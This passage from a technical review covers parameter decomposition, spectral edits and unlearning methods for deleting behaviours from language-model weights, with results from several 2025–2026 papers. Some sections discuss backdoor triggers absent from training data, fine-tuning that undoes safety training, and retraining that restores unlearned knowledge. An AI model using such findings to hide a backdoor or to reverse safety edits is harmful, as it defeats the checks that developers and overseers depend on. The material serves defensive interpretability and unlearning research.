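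Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, though not complete robustness, and suggest asking which combinations of components someone might realistically remove. An engineer normally picks components for what they do, not because removing them causes the most damage, so the 320-step result is too pessimistic for most edits. Still, low importance doesn't guarantee that a large set of components is safe to delete.

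### Agreement between runs

The same researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds. They matched each direction in one run to the most similar direction in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs.

| What they compared | Mean best-match cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD components as whole matrices | 0.28 |
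| Groups of VPD components | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

Before training, the cosines were about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole components, so the runs agree much more than they would by chance. But a cosine of 0.5 is still an angle of 60 degrees. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the remaining disagreement matters, because they think it quite possible that many different decompositions are equally faithful to the network. They consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs.

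Differences in order, sign and scale are harmless for deletion, but they can't explain why the average cosine was only 0.28. The cosine between two components, taken as whole matrices, is the product of the cosine between their write directions and the cosine between their read directions. Flipping both signs or rescaling a vector doesn't change this product, and the search for the best match accounts for differences in order.

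Two runs may also divide the same block differently. This is harmless if the engineer deletes the entire block, because its components have the same sum in both runs. If the runs do differ in this way, grouping the components should improve agreement considerably, but it raised the cosine only from 0.28 to 0.32. The small gain may be partly due to the grouping method, which the researchers had not tuned carefully.

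A third kind of disagreement involves directions that are absent from the data. If the second coordinate of every activation is zero, the read directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) give identical responses, even though they are 45 degrees apart. Two write directions can also differ in a way that doesn't affect any later layer. The difference between the read directions is harmless only while the second coordinate stays zero. A backdoor trigger that was missing from the data might make it nonzero, and then the two deletions would have different effects.

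The disagreement is harmful when components that look like counterparts respond to different inputs or affect later layers differently. Cosines can't distinguish this case from the third one. A more informative test would delete each run's matched components from the model separately and compare the resulting predictions. Transcoders trained on each layer's output show high agreement, but this doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because such a transcoder has to reproduce the entire output, including parts that don't affect later layers.

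### Components tied to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that VPD's training signal is too indirect for large models, because it comes from the final predictions and has to pass back through all the later layers. Their alternative, activation-supported decomposition, trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream together with the components of a weight matrix. Each latent acts as a switch for one component. The layer's output is approximated by

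Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

where g_c is 1 if latent c is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes the error in this output and in the autoencoder's reconstruction.

They compared the two methods on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. To test interpretability, they showed a language model four examples on which a component was active and one that belonged to another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Qwen, the language model chose correctly 57 percent of the time for their components and 22 percent for VPD's, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

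For the editing test, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and chose a target feature from it. They then deleted the components with the largest estimated effect on the target and measured how much of the total change in features fell on the target. These are the results for Qwen:

| Method | Share of change on one target | Compared with random deletion | Share on several targets | Compared with random deletion |
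|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 5.3% | 6.7 times | 4.4% | 11.1 times |
| VPD | 2.0% | 0.9 times | 1.7% | 0.8 times |

The new method is clearly better here, but about 95 percent of the change still fell on other features. One likely reason is that the switches aren't part of the weights. Subtracting u_c v_cᵀ from W changes the output on every input with a nonzero dot product with v_c, including inputs where the switch was off. VPD trains its components to be removable on such inputs, but Cao and colleagues left out that requirement. They also don't require the components to sum to W, so deleting one may subtract something that W never contained.

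Their own tests of VPD's removal requirement gave mixed results. With a direct reconstruction loss added, VPD's edits of single targets on Qwen reached 1.1 times the random baseline, but only 0.4 times without the removal requirement. However, adding a version of the requirement to a transcoder lowered its result from 2.5 to 1.0. They concede that the requirement may still be valuable for editing.

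The comparison may also have put VPD at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues gave the importance penalty the same weight for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe this setting as one of the most sensitive and recommend adjusting it for each model. However, adjusting it automatically during training didn't make VPD's components on Qwen any more interpretable. VPD has therefore not yet been shown to work on large models.

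### Sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with VPD in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They left the original version of VPD out of their circuit comparison because it did not reproduce the model's predictions well enough when they used it to replace a single matrix.

Their own method writes W approximately as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each component reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. The method minimizes the average squared error in the layer's output on sample activations while limiting the number of nonzero entries. It matched the fidelity of transcoders and similar methods with less than 1 percent as much data. At equal fidelity, its circuits needed fewer connections to reproduce a behavior. They applied it to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2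 small. For GPT-2 small, the nonzero entries needed some further training.

A circuit with fewer connections is easier to inspect, but the number of connections depends on the coordinates. Rotating the residual stream as described earlier leaves the model's function unchanged, but it would generally fill the sparse factors with nonzero numbers, so the method would have to choose different components. This matters less on the side of a matrix that connects to neurons, where the architecture provides a privileged basis. Finding the best sparse factors is also NP-hard, and the method only finds an approximate solution, so its components are not guaranteed to be unique.

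### Unique components in one pass

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, claim to decompose a model into unique components in a single forward pass, without any training. The user divides the inputs into a target set, such as pictures of cats, and a reference set. For a given layer, let Σ⁺ be the sum of xxᵀ over the target inputs and Σ⁻ the same sum over the reference inputs. The part of W that belongs to the target is then

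W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹,

with a pseudoinverse if the inverse doesn't exist. In the two-behavior example, with d₁ as the target and d₂ as the reference, this gives exactly a₁b₁ᵀ, which is the correct edit.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. It makes W⁺ as close as possible to W on the target inputs and to zero on the reference inputs, and among equally good solutions it picks the smallest. That solution is unique for a given set of inputs, but it can change when the inputs do. Take the three directions at 120 degrees, with d₁ as the target and d₂ and d₃ as references. The formula gives

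W⁺ = ⅔ W d₁d₁ᵀ.

Subtracting this leaves a third of the response to d₁ and adds a third of that response to the output on each of d₂ and d₃. If the reference set contains ten copies of each of its inputs, the factor drops from 2/3 to 1/6 and five sixths of the response to d₁ remains, even though the network and its behaviors are unchanged.

Kwon and colleagues derive the formula by requiring that W⁺ give exactly zero on every reference input. When the reference inputs span the whole space, as d₂ and d₃ span the plane, only W⁺ = 0 meets this requirement. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the formula acts as a soft filter.

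They also treat each layer separately and set the network's initial weights to zero, on the grounds that random weights contribute little to what it learns. That is unreasonable for a fine-tuned model, which starts from the base model's weights, but a second version of the formula uses the weight difference instead of W. Even then, the method can't discover a behavior that the user hasn't already identified. If every target prompt combines the trigger with a formal tone, so that the target is d₁ + d₂ and the reference is d₂, the method returns (a₁ + a₂)b₁ᵀ, which again removes both behaviors.

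### Several circuits for one behavior

All these methods look for a single account of how a network produces a behavior, but there may be several, like the 85 subnetworks that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network. They say that having several accounts may not matter for prediction or control. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving its focus away from complete explanations of networks.

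Another possible reply is that the test was too weak. A subnetwork that works when everything else is off may fail when other parts are partly on, as the lookup table does, so the stricter test might eliminate many of the 85. But it can't eliminate all ambiguity, because networks can contain genuine backups. Suppose two components each add 1 to a quantity that a later layer caps at 1. If the first has importance 1 and the second has importance 0, every permitted mask gives the right output. The reverse assignment works equally well and has the same total importance.

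In this example, even if both components are perfectly identifiable, we can't identify which one the network needs. An engineer who deletes only the one marked as important will see no change, because the other still brings the quantity up to 1. Removing the behavior requires deleting both, including the one whose measured importance was zero.

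## What happened when components were deleted

A deletion experiment has to measure the target behavior, what else changed, and whether the behavior returns after a little more training. Researchers have run such experiments on directions from SVD and PCA and, more recently, on components from parameter decomposition.

### Directions learned in safety training

Even a small share of harmful examples in a customer's fine-tuning data can undo a language model's safety training, so companies that offer fine-tuning have a practical reason to want selective deletion. If safety training changed the weights along directions that other training doesn't use, a company could remove those directions from every later update and keep the rest of the update.

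In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They applied SVD to the weight difference between each safety-trained model and its base model, and made the strongest write directions the columns of a matrix U. A later update Δ splits into a part inside the subspace spanned by these columns, UUᵀΔ, and a part outside it, Δ − UUᵀΔ.

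They fine-tuned the models on math problems, on harmful answers, and on a mixture with 20 percent harmful answers. They measured utility as the share of school math problems a model solved. To measure harmfulness, they had another language model rate the fine-tuned model's replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

The subspace held no larger a share of the harmful updates than of the math updates, and random subspaces of the same size held just as much of both. But keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace preserved more of both the math skill and the harmfulness than keeping an equally large part in a random subspace. The strongest directions of safety training thus seem to be directions along which any training has a large effect on behavior.

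For the mixture, Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part inside the subspace. Utility fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. But their table of scores for the mixture is labeled as the opposite edit, which keeps only the part inside, and the scores fit that label because they rise with the size of the subspace. In Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, keeping the strongest half of the directions preserved 62, 33 and 14 percent of the gain in math accuracy, and 41, 42 and 45 percent of the rise in harmfulness. The math gain survived better than the harmfulness only in the smallest model, so this edit doesn't reliably separate the two.

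The experiment rules out a narrower class of edits than the paper's title suggests. Multiplying Δ by UUᵀ acts only on write directions, so it treats everything written along a given direction the same way, whatever input caused it. For example, it can't separate the backdoor from the medical response in the matrix (1, 1), because the two share a write direction.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. This doesn't show that the two kinds of activations are inseparable either, because two sets of vectors can span the same plane and still point in different directions within it, as d₁ and d₂ do.

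### Safety regions from different datasets

SVD may be the wrong way to find the parts that matter for safety. Other methods look for a "safety region" among parts that the architecture already provides, such as single weights or neurons. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a real region should be the same whichever set of harmful questions is used to find it. They ran each of four published methods on ten datasets, then measured the overlap between the ten resulting regions by dividing the number of parts in all ten by the number in at least one.

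| Parts that make up the region | Overlap | Overlap without parts important for harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, two scoring rules | 0.28–0.72 | 0.15–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| LoRA weights, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

They could not reproduce the fourth method, which selects whole layers.

The measure is strict because a part counts only if all ten datasets select it. If the ten regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.29 means that the common core makes up between 29 and 80 percent of each region, reaching 80 percent if no two regions share any other parts. The first column of results is therefore less damaging than it looks. The second column is more damaging, because the overlap drops sharply once Li and colleagues exclude the parts that harmless questions also need, which shows that much of what the regions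 share is general ability.

Rotation indeterminacy could explain some of the disagreement over LoRA weights, because the method selects the largest entries of the factors A and B, and two adapters with the same product can have their large entries in different places. It can't explain the disagreement over single weights and neurons, because those are the same parts in every run.

### The rank of a learned behavior

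Deleting a few strong components can work only if they hold most of what the model learned. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) describe a case where they don't in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained copies of a language model to write programs by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Some copies were trained with a strict reward, which required a program to pass every test, and others with a loose reward, which required it to pass only tests with small inputs that slow programs can also pass. On hard problems, the copies trained with the loose reward wrote about twice as many programs that ran out of time or memory as those trained with the strict one (17.3 against 8.7 percent in one comparison).

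In a model with 32 billion parameters, they applied SVD to the difference between two such copies. The ten largest singular values accounted for 10 to 19 percent of the squared size of each layer's change, well above the roughly 1 percent expected from random noise in a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns. But even the largest fifth accounted for less than 80 percent.

A high rank doesn't prove that the behavior is spread over many components, because two training runs also differ in ways unrelated to it. An experiment on whole layers suggests that some of the weight changes here were unrelated to the behavior. Almost all 64 layers had changed by similar amounts, but when Zheng and colleagues swapped layers between the two copies, swapping the first and last quarters made almost no difference. Swapping the middle half transferred the whole shift in behavior, and swapping just eight of those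 layers transferred about half of it. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect, as was the size of singular values in attention heads.

They started from the strict copy and moved its weights further away from the loose copy, along the whole difference between them, rather than deleting individual singular directions. The edited model's programs ran out of time or memory less often, and on problems that both it and the strict model solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. But more programs gave wrong answers. The trained copies already showed the same trade-off, with wrong answers or crashes on 49.0 percent of hard problems under the strict reward and 37.5 percent under a loose one. Pushing the weights too far also produced answers that the testing software couldn't read. Moving the weights along the whole difference thus controls the unwanted behavior,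 but it also affects whether answers are correct and readable.

### Subtracting a task subspace

UNLEARN tries to protect related abilities by setting shared directions aside before it subtracts anything. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describe the method, which they introduced in 2025. For each layer in turn, it trains a low-rank matrix T on the task to forget while the rest of the model stays fixed. It does the same for related tasks. It then subtracts from each singular vector of T its projections onto the singular vectors of the related tasks, which gives a new matrix T′. The edited weights are

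W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T,

where α between 0 and 1 sets how much protection the related tasks get.

The earlier two-behavior matrix shows that this step can protect a related behavior when the singular vectors represent inputs, but can fail when they are already the correct read directions. If T reads along the input d₁ and the related matrix reads along d₂, removing the overlap turns d₁ into (1, 0), which is b₁, the correct read direction. But if the two matrices already read along b₁ and b₂, removing the overlap turns b₁ into (0.64, −0.48), the read direction of the projection edit, which made d₂ trigger behavior 1. Shared directions should therefore be set aside by comparing inputs rather than read directions.

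Lizzo and Heck tested their method, UNLEARN, on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts about invented authors. A statistical test compares the edited model with a model that never learned the facts, and the edit passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning the test finds no clear difference. On Llama 3, UNLEARN passed with a p-value of 0.257 and reduced the model's utility score only from 0.623 to 0.605. None of the six other methods passed. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the facts less likely, reduced utility to zero.

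Those tests were in English. After the same edit, they asked about the same facts in other languages:

| Language of the test | Utility before | Utility after | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.623 | 0.605 | 0.257 |
| Spanish | 0.592 | 0.511 | 0.197 |
| Italian | 0.610 | 0.517 | 0.249 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.174 |
| Hindi | 0.410 | 0.284 | 0.040 |

The edit failed the test in Hindi script. When Lizzo and Heck removed the facts in Hindi instead, the edit passed in Hindi but failed in English, Spanish and Italian. They attribute this to a subspace shared by all the languages and a smaller one for each language. Deleting the shared subspace caused forgetting in every language, while deleting one language's own subspace mainly affected that language.

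The table also shows an off-target effect that the English test does not detect. Utility fell by 3 percent in English, but by 14 percent in Spanish and 31 percent in Hindi. Setting aside directions shared with related tasks can protect only the tasks that researchers include.

### Memorized text

Language models can reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed much of this ability without using a list of those passages. Their edit uses curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's error rises as the weights move in some direction.

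The error rises steeply in a few directions around a single memorized passage. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts use remain steep. The flattest components should therefore contain more memorized text.

To find them, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP matrix, they averaged xxᵀ over its inputs x and ggᵀ over the gradients g at its output. Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of the first average, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and let uᵢ and λᵢ be those of the second. Then

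W = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ,

and the curvature along the component uᵢvⱼᵀ is approximately λᵢμⱼ. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

For comparison, the researchers deleted weak singular components and tried Balanced Subnet, which trains a mask over individual weights using examples of passages to forget. Perplexity measures the model's error on ordinary text, and lower is better.

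| Edit | Training passages recited | Famous quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Delete low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Delete weak singular components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Balanced Subnet was trained on other passages from the same source as those in the first column, and it did much worse on the quotations. The two spectral edits needed no list of passages, although the researchers used memorized examples to choose which layers to edit.

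The SVD edit did nearly as well as the curvature edit here. The difference was larger in a model with one billion parameters, which still recited 27.7 percent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6 percent after the SVD edit. It was also larger in an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Both edits reduced how often the classifier gave these images their memorized wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. It then gave the true label for 66.5 percent of them after the curvature edit and 58.9 percent after the SVD edit.

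Both edits delete a large group of components together, so neither requires knowing which component holds which passage. This avoids much of the identifiability problem, but it also removes everything else in the group. After the curvature edit, the language model's scores were 95 to 106 percent of their original values on tests of logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions whose answers were in the prompt. They were only 74 to 86 percent on factual questions whose answers were not in the prompt, and 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic. Accuracy fell most on rarer facts. It fell by 78 percent for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city.

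In one word problem, the damage was limited to the final calculation. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, including the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave a total of 220 instead of the original's correct 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or whether exact calculation needs directions that few other texts use. In either case, low average curvature identifies rarely used components, which don't necessarily store memorized content.

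### Retraining

Someone who has the weights can also retrain a model after an edit, which often restores what developers tried to remove. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They applied PCA to the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the texts it was meant to forget. The usual unlearning methods, which train the model further, mostly changed the activations along the few directions of greatest variance. Retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of the change along those directions, but much less along low-variance directions.

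They explain the difference with a linear approximation of training. If σₖ² is the variance along direction k, the share of the change that T steps of retraining reverse is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

for some constant c. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. Enough retraining to reverse 99 percent of the change along the first then reverses only about 4.5 percent along the second. The derivation assumes that the retraining texts have the same main directions as the texts to forget.

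This suggests targeting the minor directions when unlearning. Xiao and colleagues removed the mean and the strongest principal components from the activations before computing the unlearning objective, so training had to act mostly on the rest. They combined this with an existing technique that removes dominant components from the gradient before each training step.

In one test, they unlearned a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, retrained on 80 percent of the set, and measured accuracy on the other 20 percent. Guessing should give about 25 percent. These are the results for one unlearning method, called MLP Breaking, with accuracy on a general knowledge test in the last column:

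| Version | Before retraining | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| Standard | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| Minor components in the objective | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| Dominant components removed from the gradient | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| Both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The new objective helped little by itself. Removing dominant components from the gradient helped much more, and combining the two worked best, with hardly any loss of general knowledge. The ranking was the same with a second unlearning method, but its accuracy after retraining was still 43.3 percent with both changes.

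The result shows that testing a model only right after an edit can be misleading. The standard version appeared to have removed the knowledge, but retraining on other questions restored almost all of it. By the same theory, deleting low-curvature components should be fairly hard to reverse, because many of them read directions in which the activations vary little. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless expect that memorized text would tend to resurface after further training.

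### Targeted parameter decomposition

Every edit so far used directions chosen for their variance, strength or curvature. Parameter decomposition instead trains components to be removable, but VPD is expensive because it decomposes the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts that a model needs for chosen inputs, which can be as few as two short prompts. Each matrix becomes

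W = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ + Δ,

where the catch-all component Δ is whatever the C learned components leave over. Δ can have full rank, and the method makes no attempt to interpret it.

Training alternates between target inputs and ordinary text. On target inputs, a search looks for the most damaging way to turn down Δ and the supposedly unimportant components, so the important components have to reproduce the model's output on their own. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on, and random masks turn down the unimportant components. The penalty on importance applies to both kinds of text. A component that matters only for ordinary text therefore adds to the penalty without any benefit, so training moves its contents into Δ.

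The two-behavior example shows why the ordinary text is needed. Suppose the target is d₁ and we want the component a₁b₁ᵀ. Since b₂ is perpendicular to d₁, the component

a₁(b₁ + t b₂)ᵀ

gives the correct output on d₁ for every value of t. A method that sees only d₁ can't choose among them. But subtracting this component changes the output on d₂ by −t a₁, so a poor choice of t makes d₂ produce behavior 1. Including d₂ as ordinary text settles the matter. Unless t is zero, the component affects the output on d₂, and the method has to count it as important there. The cheapest choice is t = 0.

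Vigouroux and Sharkey first checked the method on a toy network with 100 input features, each with its own component. When they targeted three features, the method found exactly the three matching components in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition.

In a second toy network, one matrix passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged, which takes two components. When the target was a single input feature, the method found only one component, which passes on that feature's direction. With three features as the target, it found the complete matrix. The target inputs therefore limit how much of a larger operation the method can recover.

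### Agreement between seeds

They next decomposed the four-layer language model from the VPD study, using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as targets. Python programmers usually continue these with "np" and "pd", and so does the model. Two runs with different random seeds agreed much better than full decompositions of the same model, whose directions had an average cosine of only about 0.5. Read directions agreed especially well, but write directions in the query and key matrices agreed less. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute this to a drift in which the two sides of an attention head rotate together, which leaves attention scores unchanged. The strict removal test should prevent this drift, but evidently doesn't do so completely.

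They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 components from the joint run, 18 matched only the run for numpy, 19 matched only the run for pandas, and 32 matched both. The remaining eight had no strong match.

The better agreement is partly agreement on coarser parts, so it doesn't mean that the method has found the same parts as VPD more reliably. The two prompts need 77 components here, compared with 1,708 in the full decomposition. Like a dictionary, the targeted method can merge components of the same matrix that are always active together in the same proportion. Two prompts of three tokens each offer few chances to tell such components apart, and splitting them requires more varied target inputs.

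### Deleting and exchanging numpy and pandas

For the main editing experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The decomposition produced 248 components. They deleted each one separately and measured how much the model's predictions changed on the two prompts. Some deletions affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both. No component was irrelevant to both prompts, because Δ contained everything that was.

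To look for off-target effects, the researchers ran each edited model on more than 100,000 tokens of ordinary text that didn't contain the prompts. They recorded the 99th percentile of the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which would catch damage that an average could hide. Components that mattered for only one prompt had little effect on ordinary text. Some components that mattered for both prompts were also used often elsewhere, such as those that respond to the start of every line.

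Deleting the components specific to one prompt completely suppressed that prompt's completion. The model no longer completed "import numpy as" with "np", or "import pandas as" with "pd". Its predictions on other text stayed almost identical, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

As a control, they repeated the decomposition without ordinary text or a catch-all component. The resulting components reproduced the model's output on both prompts, but deleting any of them caused heavy side effects on other text, as the toy calculation predicts when nothing constrains t. Accurate reconstruction of a behavior is therefore very weak evidence that its components are safe to delete.

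Next, the researchers swapped write directions within two pairs of components in the ninth block (by the paper's numbering). One pair was in the attention layer's value matrix and the other in the MLP, and each had one component specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They left the read directions alone and rescaled the write directions to allow for the different strengths of the two responses. The edited model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. On most other tokens the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for a different reason.

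The exchange is a stronger test than deletion, because a deletion can succeed by breaking something the behavior needs. For the exchange to work, the read directions have to detect the right prompt and the write directions have to carry the right answer. The decomposition wasn't trained for this, and the researchers tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the best result from many attempts. The behavior was an easy target, though, because it consists of two short, fixed phrases that the researchers knew in advance.

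### A whole skill

CSS, the language for styling web pages, is a much broader target. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model for CSS code, using about 7 percent of the computation that the full VPD decomposition needed. They found 1,638 components, compared with about 10,000 in the full one.

A model with only these components still predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original. On English and other programming languages, the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to repeat one token, such as "the" on English text.

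Deleting a skill was harder than keeping it, because many of the 1,638 components also respond to other text, and deleting them all would damage much more than CSS. The researchers therefore looked for components that were often active on CSS but rarely on general text, and examined them by hand. One helps predict units such as "px" after numbers. Another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such a component worsened predictions on CSS but not on other languages. Some components also responded within HTML or Python files, but in the examples for one of them, it was responding to snippets of CSS in those files.

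Each deletion removed one small part of the model's CSS skill. The deletions don't show that anyone could remove the whole skill without harming other abilities. If the model uses the same components for CSS and for other code, even a perfect decomposition would not make that possible.

### Redundant copies

In targeted decomposition, a backup like the one in the earlier capped-quantity example ends up inside Δ, where nobody would look for it. Vigouroux and Sharkey test for such backups by deleting a component from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model that contains only the important components. If a backup exists outside the important components, the deletion should do more damage in the reduced model, where the backup is missing. They flag a component when deleting it raises the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

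To check that the test works, they built a small network with a known backup. It had two attention layers and learned to copy a number from one position to the next. During training, they randomly switched off each layer 40 percent of the time, but never both at once, so each had to learn the whole task. The decomposition missed many of the attention components, and the test flagged the ones that had a hidden equivalent.

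The test found no sign of missing backups in the numpy and pandas decomposition, which fits the success of the deletion. It flagged some components in the CSS decomposition, which is therefore probably an incomplete account of the skill. But the test works for only a small fraction of components, because unless a backup compensates almost completely, the deletion disrupts the full model too much for a fair comparison.

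Several components can also support the same prediction without being backups for one another. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the four-layer model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". The original model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. This fell to 0.158 when they deleted one component alone, to 0.243 when they deleted another alone, and to 0.046 when they deleted both.

If neither component compensates for the loss of the other, each deletion should multiply the odds of the closing angle bracket by the same factor whether or not the other component is present. The odds are 1.21 in the original model, 0.188 after the first component is deleted and 0.321 after the second is deleted instead. Deleting both should then give odds of 0.188 × 0.321 / 1.21 ≈ 0.050, or a probability of about 0.048. The measured value is almost the same, so neither component seems to act as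 a backup for the other. Deleting only one would still leave much of the behavior in place. Even after both deletions, the model still tended to close brackets, but its probability shifted from the angle bracket to other delimiters, such as a closing parenthesis.

### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues compared editing a model through its components with ordinary fine-tuning by trying to turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edited model should predict "o" after a colon or similar character that begins an emoticon. These characters have many other uses, so the edit has to depend on context.

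VPD found six components in one MLP matrix that respond specifically to the start of an emoticon. The researchers picked one of them, kept its read direction, and replaced its write direction with one that strongly raises the score of "o". As a baseline, they trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples. The training rewarded predicting "o" and penalized changes to the predictions for the 20 tokens on either side.

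The manual edit worked, but the adapter trained on 947 examples achieved a better balance between predicting "o" and leaving predictions on other text unchanged, both near emoticons and across the dataset. The adapter trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit near emoticons, where training had penalized side effects, but worse across the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues call the task cherry-picked because they chose it knowing that the model had components devoted to emoticons. However, they used the first editing technique they tried, and some of the side effects may come from the layer between the edited matrix and the output.

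The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, since VPD had in effect labeled their training data by identifying where the chosen component was important. For a behavior that engineers can't easily describe or collect examples of, a component's read direction may therefore be more useful for finding training examples than for making the edit.

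## What a basis must satisfy before a part is deleted

Several of these edits removed the behavior but also damaged something else, so an engineer needs conditions to check before relying on a deletion. Some follow from algebra and hold for any network. Others require measurements on the model being edited, and a few are judgments about how much damage is acceptable.

### Accuracy

Suppose the network uses the component uvᵀ and a method returns ûv̂ᵀ, where all four vectors have length one. Let α be the angle between the write directions u and û, and β the angle between the read directions v and v̂. Subtracting the estimate instead of the true component leaves a squared error (in the Frobenius norm) of

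‖uvᵀ − ûv̂ᵀ‖² = 1 + 1 − 2(u · û)(v · v̂) = 2 − 2 cos α cos β.

If the engineer does nothing, the whole unwanted component remains, and the squared error is 1. Deletion therefore reduces this error only if cos α cos β exceeds 1/2.

| Cosine on both sides | Angle | Squared error after deletion | Squared error with the best scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 1.02 | 0.76 |
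| 0.9 | 26° | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At a cosine of 0.7, which researchers often use as the threshold for matching two dictionary directions, deletion is slightly worse than leaving the model alone. The last column shows the result of subtracting only a fraction of the estimate. The best fraction is cos α cos β, which reduces the squared error to 1 − cos²α cos²β. This is never worse than doing nothing, but choosing the fraction requires knowing the angles, and at low cosines most of the behavior survives.

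The formula weights every input direction equally, but real activations are not spread evenly across directions. In the two-behavior example, the edit that projects out d₁ has the correct write direction, the best possible scale, and a read direction whose cosine with the correct one is 0.8. Its squared error is 0.36, but its output is correct on d₁ and off by 0.6 on d₂.

Deleting the top singular component in the same example leaves a squared error of exactly 1, so this edit is no closer to the correct one than making no edit. SVD returns that same component every time, so agreement between random seeds is not evidence of accuracy. Disagreement can still indicate an error. If two runs return directions 60 degrees apart, as full parameter decompositions do on average, at least one of them is 30 degrees or more from any single true direction.

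### Deleting a whole block

An engineer can sometimes avoid choosing between directions by deleting the subspace that contains them. Let the columns of V be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. Removing the subspace from every input changes W to W(I − VVᵀ). If R is a rotation, then

VR(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ,

so rotating the directions inside the subspace has no effect on the edit. The same is true of a block of components with sum ABᵀ, even if R is any invertible matrix, because the mixing leaves the sum unchanged.

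*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) defines this weaker kind of identifiability. A method block-identifies a group of hidden variables if its estimate is an invertible function of the true group, so the estimate contains all of the group's information and nothing else. For a weight edit, the function must also be linear, or there may be no subspace to delete.

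Independent subspace analysis is a version of ICA that assumes groups of sources are independent of one another but allows sources within a group to depend on each other. For example, if the strengths of two behaviors lie evenly spread around a circle, they are dependent, and no pair of axes fits better than any other. According to *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, the sources are determined up to the order of the groups and an invertible map within each group. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (2026) gives the conditions of a uniqueness theorem that Gutch and Theis proved in 2012. The groups must have finite covariances, none may be Gaussian, and no linear map may split a group into smaller independent ones.

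That is enough to determine a deletion. Let the columns of Dₖ be the directions of group k, and let Bₖᵀ be the corresponding rows of D⁻¹. The group's part of the weight matrix is

W Dₖ Bₖᵀ.

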